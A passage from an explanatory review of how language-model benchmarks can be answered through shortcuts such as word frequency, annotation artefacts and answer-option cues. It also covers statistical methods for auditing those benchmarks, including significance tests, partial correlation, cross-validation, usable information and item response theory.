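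They found the same order in OLMo-2, a family of models trained on natural text. At the earliest available checkpoint of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. In nine of the 18 versions, the correct answer was the smaller value, so the more frequent option was usually wrong. Frequency was still the best predictor in eight of those nine. A model using frequency as a clue to size would have chosen the rarer option in those versions. The largest model later learned to compare the values on some tasks, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned to compare country areas. The two smallest models never learned to compare areas.

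A model can therefore use frequency in place of a skill early in training and acquire the skill later. But the small models kept some of the bias, remaining more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. Weaker knowledge of rare countries can't easily explain this, since each pair combines a better-known country with a less-known one, whichever is right. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found a similar bias in fully trained models.

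Recalling facts is different, because a model usually can't infer a fact that was missing from its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurred in the training text strongly predicted whether an OLMo model recalled it, and that this relation strengthened during training. One would expect this if models learn common facts better, rather than using frequency as a substitute for knowledge.

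All of this depends on knowing what was in the training text, and outside measures are imperfect substitutes. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and found that models' judgments of popularity matched mentions in the training text more closely than they matched Wikipedia page views. When the text is secret but the model's parameters are public, researchers may be able to estimate how often terms occurred in training from the model's internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) did this and found that the representations held information about frequency that the model's output probabilities did not. Outside researchers have access to neither the training text nor the parameters of the leading commercial models.

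## Answers that can be found without reading the question

The wording of a test item can contain clues to the answer other than word frequency. Researchers look for them with a partial-input baseline, a system that is given too little of each item to answer it legitimately. It is given the hypothesis without the premise in natural language inference, or the options without the question in a multiple-choice test. If it still does clearly better than guessing, something in the part it was given predicts the gold labels.

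### How crowd workers gave the labels away

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. A worker read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction).

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses, and 53.9% and 52.3% of those in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

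The clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers could easily contradict a caption by writing that nobody was there or that the people in it were asleep, so negation words and "sleeping" suggest contradiction. For neutral sentences, they often added a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For entailments, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least", the same kind of shift towards general words that makes predicate frequency informative. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

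Some of these patterns may come from the instructions. The example shown to SNLI workers paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" both became telltale words for entailment.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets by whether their classifier was right. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap probably overstates that reliance, because mislabelled items are more common in the hard part, as they are among questions where word frequency favours the wrong answer. A model that used only the classifier's clues would also have failed on nearly all the hard items, so the best model must have made considerable use of the premises.

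### Ten datasets, several kinds of clue

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always choosing the most common label. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
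| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions with their answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 61.1 | 57.5 |

The clues in SNLI were those that Gururangan and colleagues had found. For instance, all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. In FN+, the clue was bad grammar. Its hypotheses were made by replacing single words in a sentence, and wrong replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Only 20% of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

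Hypotheses in SPR state, for example, that someone or something in the premise was sentient, and the network learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Without seeing the premises, it scored higher than the best published system that used them, which scored 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues don't consider it wrong for a system to use such knowledge about the world, but it isn't inference from a premise.

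On the other four datasets, the network just gave the most common label, but this doesn't show that those items can't be answered without their premises. One of the four, DPR, includes the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a reader can reject without seeing anything else. A low partial-input score means only that the system tested found no clue, and a stronger system might find one.

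A model that sees the whole input can also score close to one that sees only part of it without relying on the same clues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a benchmark written in three rounds by people trying to fool existing models. On the last two rounds, a model trained on the benchmark's hypotheses alone scored 42.6% and 41.5%, and the same model trained with the premises as well scored 43.3% and 43.0%. The model trained with premises reached about 86% on MultiNLI, so it had learned to use them, but the later rounds were too hard for it.

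Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the artefacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The patterns in the crowd workers' hypotheses seem to appear more consistently in GPT-4's.

### The word "not" in arguments

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a benchmark of 1,970 items about everyday arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to a claim. The system has to pick the warrant that supports the given claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to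 Google. The other warrant, that all other search engines do redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) report that BERT reached 77.0% in the best of 20 runs (the median was 71.2%), compared with an average of 79.8% for people without training in reasoning. The result surprised them because the task requires background knowledge that nobody had supplied. They suspected that cue words in the warrants explained the result, and defined three quantities to measure these cues.

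- A cue's *applicability* is the number of items in which it occurs in exactly one of the two warrants.
- Its *productivity* π is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one.
- Its *coverage* ξ is its applicability divided by the total number of items.

With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity differs from 0.5. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. In 1,000 items, about 640 would have "not" in just one warrant, and that warrant would be correct in about 390 of them. Picking it whenever possible and guessing on the other 360 items gives

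accuracy = ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.39 + 0.18 = 0.57

On the test items alone, "not" had a productivity of only 0.52 and a coverage of 0.77, and the same rule would score about 51.5%. So "not" by itself explains almost none of BERT's result. There were many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". Niven and Kao found that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

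BERT's scores on items with parts removed show how much the cues could contribute together. Its best runs scored 71.2% with only the warrants, 75.0% with the warrants and the reason, and 73.2% with the warrants and the claim. Niven and Kao add the gains of about four and two points to 71 and get 77, which they take to account for BERT's entire performance. That sum is shaky because it uses the best runs. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when BERT also saw the reason.

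Their second experiment is much more convincing. They negated each claim, which makes the other warrant the correct one, and added these mirrored items to the originals. Every warrant is then right in one version of an item and wrong in the other, so a system that ignores the claim will pick the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test set, and its best run reached 53.3%.

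Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That conclusion is fair for BERT trained on those 1,210 items, where cues in the warrants helped predict the answer, but it doesn't show what BERT could learn from balanced items. BERT did score above chance after training on mirrored items, though Niven and Kao attribute that to other patterns, in how claims and warrants go together.

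### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

Most of the best-known tests of language models are multiple-choice. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

Raw scores are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options. If a model can identify the answer to a share k of the items and guesses among n options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. The last column of the table gives the value of k calculated from this formula.

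| Test | Options | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) | Answered beyond guessing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |

When different writers produce the right and wrong options, a classifier can learn to tell the writers apart. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, which consists of exam questions from 57 subjects. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and this seems to have made the right ones easier to spot.

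MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the model in this test saw neither the image nor the question. Models that are only prompted with the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself, but the fine-tuned model did better on GoldenSwag. Fine-tuning measures how much the options give away, while prompting measures only how much of that a model picks up without training. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after fine-tuning.

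Chandak and colleagues give examples of cues the classifier may have used. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists many more cell components than any other. In a physics question, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the right one is just "0".

TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, shows how hard such cues are to remove. Its first multiple-choice version had one right answer and usually four or five wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. If only one option can be right, two that mean the same must both be wrong. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, calculated that eliminating such options and picking the odd one out could score 79.6% with the question hidden, though a program that tried this scored only about two-thirds. TruthfulQA's makers replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that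 has one right and one wrong answer, similar in format and length where possible. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on this newer version.

In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* identified some of the remaining cues. A classifier using six surface features of an answer, such as length, hedging and negation, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. It opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, so calling an answer true only if it opens with a negation would be right (25 + 94)/2, or 59.5%, of the time. Negation is a sign of truth here, presumably because the questions invite a false belief that the right answer denies. In SNLI it was a sign of contradiction, so a system that learned the rule from either dataset would be misled on the other.

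The same six features work even better on HaluEval QA, a test of whether models recognise made-up answers. Using them to rank a random pair of one true and one made-up answer would give the right order 97.3% of the time, mostly because of length.

### How common the right option is

In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) asked whether right answers are more common in text than wrong ones. They used embeddings because word counts would treat "flu" and "influenza" as different things. For each item, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to all the options together, leaving out the question, and assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. An option's prevalence is its share of the five passages.

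The questions came from two university courses and SciQ, a school science question set. The table shows how often the right answer was the most common option.

| Question set | Items | Guessing (%) | Most prevalent option (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsychology, three options | 319 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| Biopsychology, four options | 278 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 25.0 | 27.4 |
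| SciQ | 939 | 25.0 | 34.0 |

With a few hundred items, the standard error is between two and three points, so chance could easily explain the gains of 0.9 and 2.4 points, but not the gain on SciQ. Crowd workers without expert knowledge wrote SciQ's wrong options, partly from a program's suggestions, which may be why the cue is strongest there. Zotos and colleagues found a significant difference in every set except the first when they used the average share of passages, a more sensitive measure. They found no consistent difference when they used BEIR, a larger and more general collection of text.

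Prevalence depends on more than frequency. The search uses all the options at once, so an option close in meaning to the others may match more passages without being more common. Prevalence also doesn't seem to track familiarity. When Zotos and colleagues asked people which option the public would be most likely to recognise, their choices had either no clear correlation with prevalence or a negative one. Nor did prevalence predict which questions students found easy, so there is no sign that students use this cue.

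The most prevalent option can be more or less likely than chance to be correct, depending on the source of the wrong options. Picking the most prevalent option on SciQ scored 39.0% when the model Qwen3-80B wrote new wrong options, but 19.4%, worse than guessing, when GPT-OSS-120B wrote them.

### Inferring the missing question

Some researchers question whether a high options-only score reveals a flaw. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag, with some solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag.

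Memorisation does not seem to explain how the models chose correct answers without the question. If they had memorised the tests, they should have been able to give the right letter when all the options were blank or identical, but they hardly ever beat the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they were probably comparing options. T5, an older model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but close to chance on ARC when trained on the options alone. This suggests that HellaSwag has patterns a model can learn from its training set, while success on ARC depends on broader knowledge.

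A model with broad knowledge can work out from the answer options what the question must have been. Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC, this worked about as well as answering directly from the options. In 43 of 50 items they examined where the method had led to the right answer, the invented question was answerable, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. In another 50 items with wrong answers, no invented question matched the original's meaning.

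Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models and read what some of them wrote before answering. All 12 scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Sometimes the reasoning was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false options (such as spiders eating grass) or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU if it answered correctly, compared with 9% and 13% if it answered wrongly.

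These match rates don't establish that the models found the answer by inferring the question. A model could also choose an option because of some cue and then think of a question that it would answer. That question would often match the real one if the option was right, but rarely if it was wrong. The written reasoning can't show which happened, since it may not reflect how the model chose. It passed some checks, such as whether models mentioned hints that the researchers had planted in the options, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

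Even if the models do infer the question, how to interpret their scores depends on the test. A science test is meant to measure the knowledge a model uses to reject a false statement about spiders, but not the ability to reconstruct a question from its options.

Some items are plainly faulty. In one, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

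### When the model can read the question

A model that can answer without the question may still use it when it's given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with pairs of questions that have the same two options but opposite answers. For example, "the sun" might be right for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question can't score above 50% on these pairs.

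Researchers searched six existing datasets and found 410 pairs of questions in which the right answer to each closely matched a wrong option of the other. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these 820 questions as on the original ones. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.88 and 0.91 for two versions of the prompt. If the models had ignored the questions, their order on the pairs would have been mostly noise, so this is good evidence that they used the questions.

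An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that the options hadn't raised the models' original scores. If every model gained about ten points from cues in the options, the ranking would stay the same. Models that scored higher on the full questions also tended to score higher on the options alone, so their gains could even have reinforced the ranking.

TruthfulQA offered a similar defence of its older results. If models had been picking the odd one out, the extra options should have helped them, but nearly all models scored higher with two options than with five or six. But guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. With two options, it guesses half of the remaining questions correctly and scores 80%. With five, it would score 68% by guessing, and would reach 80% only if the odd-one-out trick worked on half of the remaining questions. The comparison therefore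 rules out heavy use of the trick but not moderate use.

In one example from Chandak and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B missed a cue that would have helped it answer a physics question. Only the correct option lacked a unit. Given the full question, the model calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin and chose the option with the closest number, which was wrong.

The 2025 results on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, are more worrying. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning first, they scored only slightly higher with the questions than without them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that even the scores with the questions may come from the options. Reasoning widened the gap, as one would expect if it helped the models use the question. But on a test this hard, a small gap could also mean that the models read the questions and couldn't answer them, as with the later rounds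 of *Adversarial NLI*.

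## How to detect shortcuts in evaluation data

Partial-input scores don't show which clues a benchmark contains or whether models that see the whole item rely on them. An audit can determine both by first measuring features that are easy to count, then checking whether a system depends on them, and finally searching for clues nobody has thought of.

### Single features

The first test needs only the items and their gold labels. Gururangan and colleagues had looked for telltale words in SNLI by ranking them by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) replaced this with a significance test in *Competency Problems*. They assume that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. If three labels are equally common, each should appear on about a third of the items that contain "sleeping". Let n be the number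 of items with the word, p the share of them that have a particular label, and p0 the share expected by chance:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Suppose a word occurs in 400 items of a three-label set, and 220 of them are contradictions. Then p is 0.55 and p0 is 0.333. The standard error is √(0.222/400), or 0.0236, so z = 0.217/0.0236 ≈ 9.2.

Unlike PMI, z takes account of how often the word occurs. Here is the same word beside two others:

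| Items with the word | Share with one label | PMI (bits) | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 5.7 |

PMI ranks the rarest word first, although the four items containing it would all have that label by chance one time in 81. The most common word's association with its label is almost certainly not due to chance, but a system that relied on it would be right on 36% of the items containing that word instead of 33%. An audit should report p as well as z, because z measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the advantage.

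Testing many words produces false alarms. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so at a significance level of 0.01, about 280 would look suspicious even if none were related to the labels. Gardner and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 28,000 words, z must exceed about 5. A word found in 400 items exceeds this threshold if at least 45% of them share a label.

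This correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses weak clues. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most (k/m) × 0.05, and flags the first k words. Liu and colleagues used it when testing 97 words from the football forum for changes in meaning. The p-value for "shovel" was 0.0212, significant on its own, but rose to 0.0605 after adjustment.

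In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words than PMI would suggest, including some that look harmless. The strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis were "for" and "to". They also gave trained models single words as input and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural. The models may treat the same words differently in sentences.

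A clue with a high z can still be legitimate. For example, "amazing" really is more common in favourable film reviews. Gardner and colleagues think a test of understanding should still control for it, because a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Their assumption is harder to defend for hypernymy, since general words are more frequent in the language itself.

Auditors can also test features other than words. They can compute the correlation between a numerical feature, such as log frequency, and the gold labels, and they can test position by scoring a fixed rule, such as always picking the last item. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests position rules on benchmarks for identifying which step in an AI agent's log caused it to fail. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run can verify a decisive step for only 11.1%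 of failures. For the rest, the gold label is set by convention, usually at the point where the agent gave up, so always picking the last step is often correct. On the verified failures alone, the best fixed rule scored close to random guessing.

### Whether a system uses the feature

The next stage needs the system's outputs. When these are rankings, one can solve the earlier formula for a biased system's score to get c, the partial correlation between predictions and gold scores after controlling for frequency:

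c = (r(pg) − r(pf) r(gf)) / √((1 − r(pf)²)(1 − r(gf)²))

Suppose a system scores 0.5 on the Latin words, where frequency change correlates with the gold scores at 0.39, and its predictions correlate with frequency change at 0.8. The two correlations with frequency multiply to 0.312, and the denominator is 0.6 × 0.921, or 0.552:

c = (0.5 − 0.312) / 0.552 ≈ 0.34

About a third of the apparent agreement has disappeared. With only 40 words, the approximate 95% interval for the remaining agreement is 0.03 to 0.59, so the system probably detects something besides frequency change, but it is hard to say how much.

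This figure describes the system's success, not its bias. To measure the bias, one can exchange the roles of frequency and the gold scores, which gives the correlation between predictions and frequency after controlling for the gold scores:

(0.8 − 0.5 × 0.39) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.39²)) ≈ 0.76

If the system's predictions correlated with frequency only because the gold scores do, that correlation would be about 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.20, and this second partial correlation would be zero. A value of 0.76 is strong evidence of frequency bias, though errors in the gold scores could account for a little of it.

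Changing the feature and seeing whether the answers change gives better evidence than any correlation. Xu and Gao (2026) did this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, another study of benchmarks for finding an agent's faulty step. In one set of 311 logs from a text game, researchers had inserted the errors, and in 310 logs the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was now at the end of the log, while the error stayed where it was.

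| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels (two runs) | 99.7–100 | −30.9 and −35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels (two runs) | 99.7–100 | −97.7 and −99.0 |

The shortcut was available to all four models, but only the two trained on the benchmark's labels depended heavily on it. As a control, Xu and Gao ran a word classifier that processes each step separately and so can't detect where the reasoning stops. It lost 9.0 points, so the added text alone probably doesn't explain the larger losses. The trained models seldom switched to the new last step (at most 26 of 310 answers), so an auditor who checked only whether the answers followed the clue would have missed the dependence.

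If the items can't be edited, evaluators can examine those where the feature gives the wrong answer, as Bott and colleagues did by grouping noun pairs by frequency difference. Xu and Gao call a system's accuracy on such items its residual accuracy. On AFTraj, a set of 163 agent failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only the current step each found 82 errors. But GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, so the two found very different sets of errors. The classifier did better on the 108 errors that researchers had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on the 55 natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%), so their totals would have differed with another mix of the two types.

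### Several surface variables at once

Frequency, length and number of senses are related, so controlling for one may leave the others free to explain a score. Regression handles them together:

gold score = b₀ + b₁ × system's score + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × length + b₄ × number of senses + error

If b₁ is clearly above zero, the system's scores contain information about the gold scores that the other variables don't. A safer test is to fit the equation with and without the system's scores and compare how well each version predicts held-out items, because extra variables almost always improve the fit on the items used for fitting.

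The method works badly when the predictors are closely correlated. The standard error of b₁ grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance in the system's scores that the other variables explain. If they explain 64%, the standard error is 1.7 times as large as with unrelated variables, and if they explain 95%, it is 4.5 times as large. With 40 words, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance, so a coefficient that isn't significant is poor evidence that a system relies on surface features alone.

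Inaccurate word counts cause the opposite mistake, making a system appear to have an ability it lacks. Suppose true frequency correlates with a benchmark's gold scores at 0.8, and a system uses only frequency, with which its scores also correlate at 0.8. The system's scores then correlate with the gold scores at 0.64, and controlling for true frequency would reduce this to zero. But if the auditor's counts come from a different corpus and correlate with true frequency at only 0.8, both measured correlations with frequency fall to 0.64, and the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 0.39. This is a serious problem for language models whose training text is secret.

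Controlling for frequency can also remove real signal. A system that never uses frequency and measures the intended ability with some random error might score 0.80 on the same benchmark. Its outputs would still correlate with frequency at 0.64, because the right answers correlate with frequency. Its partial correlation with the right answers, controlling for frequency, would be only 0.62, even with perfect frequency counts. An audit should report both scores, because the lower one is no more accurate than the higher one.

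### Searching for unknown shortcuts

All of these tests require the evaluator to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. A classifier trained on the benchmark can find patterns that nobody has named, as in the partial-input results for inference and multiple-choice tests. However, many benchmarks are published without training data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers should train on the test items themselves.

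They do this by cross-validation. They split the items at random into five parts, train a model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every item has a score from a model that never trained on it. The benchmark questions are about images or videos, but the model, Qwen2-7B, sees only the text of the questions and options. They compare its score with the same model's score without this training.

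| Benchmark | Before training | Cross-validated | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that include one.

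The gain from training on a benchmark's other items separates patterns in the questions from prior knowledge. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but Qwen2-7B barely improved after training on the other items, so GPT-4o probably relied on prior knowledge. A gain doesn't show that any published model has used the patterns. But when Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it.

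*Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey of methods for testing inference data, notes that when a model scores above chance on only part of the input, the score does not reveal which clue it used. A simpler classifier can help find the clue. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of object in the question. It scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for a baseline that gives the most frequent answers. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of that type of object, because some types, such as dishwashers, hardly vary in size.

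Cross-validation can mislead if related items fall into different folds. Several questions may concern the same room, so a classifier can learn facts about it from training questions and use them on held-out ones. Keeping each scene's questions in the same fold lowered the random forest's score to 38.8%, though the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. Features based on gold answers, such as average size, must come only from the training folds. One can check this by shuffling the labels of the held-out items and confirming that their features don't change.

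### Measuring clues in bits

Accuracy is awkward for comparing clues between datasets, because chance levels differ and a model can grow more confident without changing its answers. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use a different measure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. Encrypting a text leaves all its information in place, but makes it useless to a model that can't decrypt it. Usable information is therefore defined for a particular family of models V:

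I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ (probability of the gold label) that a model in V can reach without the input, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with the input. In practice, one trains the same model twice, once with the inputs and once with blanks, and measures both on held-out items. For a single item, the information is log₂ of the gold label's probability with the input divided by its probability without it. If a model gives the right label a probability of 1/3 without the hypothesis and 0.8 with it, the hypothesis supplies log₂ 2.4, or 1.26 bits. If the probability falls to 0.1 with the hypothesis, the value is −1.74 bits, which can be a sign that the gold label is wrong.

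Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT to measure how much information different parts of the SNLI items contribute to predicting the label. The results are averages over the three labels, and the maximum, for a perfect prediction, is about 1.58 bits.

| Input | Usable information (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 |
| Both, with the words in random order | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 |
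| Only words found in both | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.00 |

The hypothesis alone supplies nearly half as much as the whole item, and word order adds very little.

The same method can test a specific suspicion. In a set of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text supplied 0.724 bits. With everything deleted except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. To find out whether these words only reflected a post's general tone, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave one model the sentiment of each post and another the sentiment plus the words. The words still added 0.482 bits. Unlike ordinary regression, this comparison controls for a variable without assuming a straight-line relation. It doesn't show whether the words are a shortcut, since slurs are also real evidence of hate speech. A different model might also extract more or less from the same text.

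### Item-level audits

Records of which models answer which items correctly can also expose a benchmark that measures more than one thing. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. When a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item provides little evidence about which model is better. Multidimensional versions estimate several abilities for each model and how much each item depends on each ability.

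Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) applies such a version to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what the benchmarks were for, yet it produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety benchmarks, was much more closely related to the reasoning dimension than to the safety one. A low score on BBQ may therefore partly reflect trouble keeping track of the people in a question. In HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the questions about copyrighted text were much less related to the safety dimension than the other questions were.

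Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses from 81 language models and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with one ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72% (a log-loss of 0.322). Using separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests raised this to about 77% (0.258). This is reasonable evidence that the single score mixes different behaviours, at least for this pool, though 81 language models are few for 398 items and many of the models are related.

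The dimensions depend on what goes into the analysis. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three main factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A second dimension is not necessarily a shortcut, since understanding a question about bias takes reasoning. A shortcut that all models use equally well would not appear as a separate dimension, because it wouldn't distinguish them.

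Item records can also help find wrong gold labels, which otherwise collect among the items where a shortcut seems to fail. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for items that stronger models were less likely to get "right". They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, according to a language model that weighed the judgments of several others. An auditor should still read the flagged items, because a correct label that goes against a bias shared by strong models will produce the same pattern.

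### When an audit finds nothing

Failing to find shortcuts is weak evidence that a benchmark has none. The result can depend on the scoring rule. For example, Brown and colleagues' result for MMMU changes from −0.7 to +5.4 when they count correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. Even the strongest partial-input baseline would also miss some shortcuts.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed one in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis of SNLI, so that the pair gives away the label:

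| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
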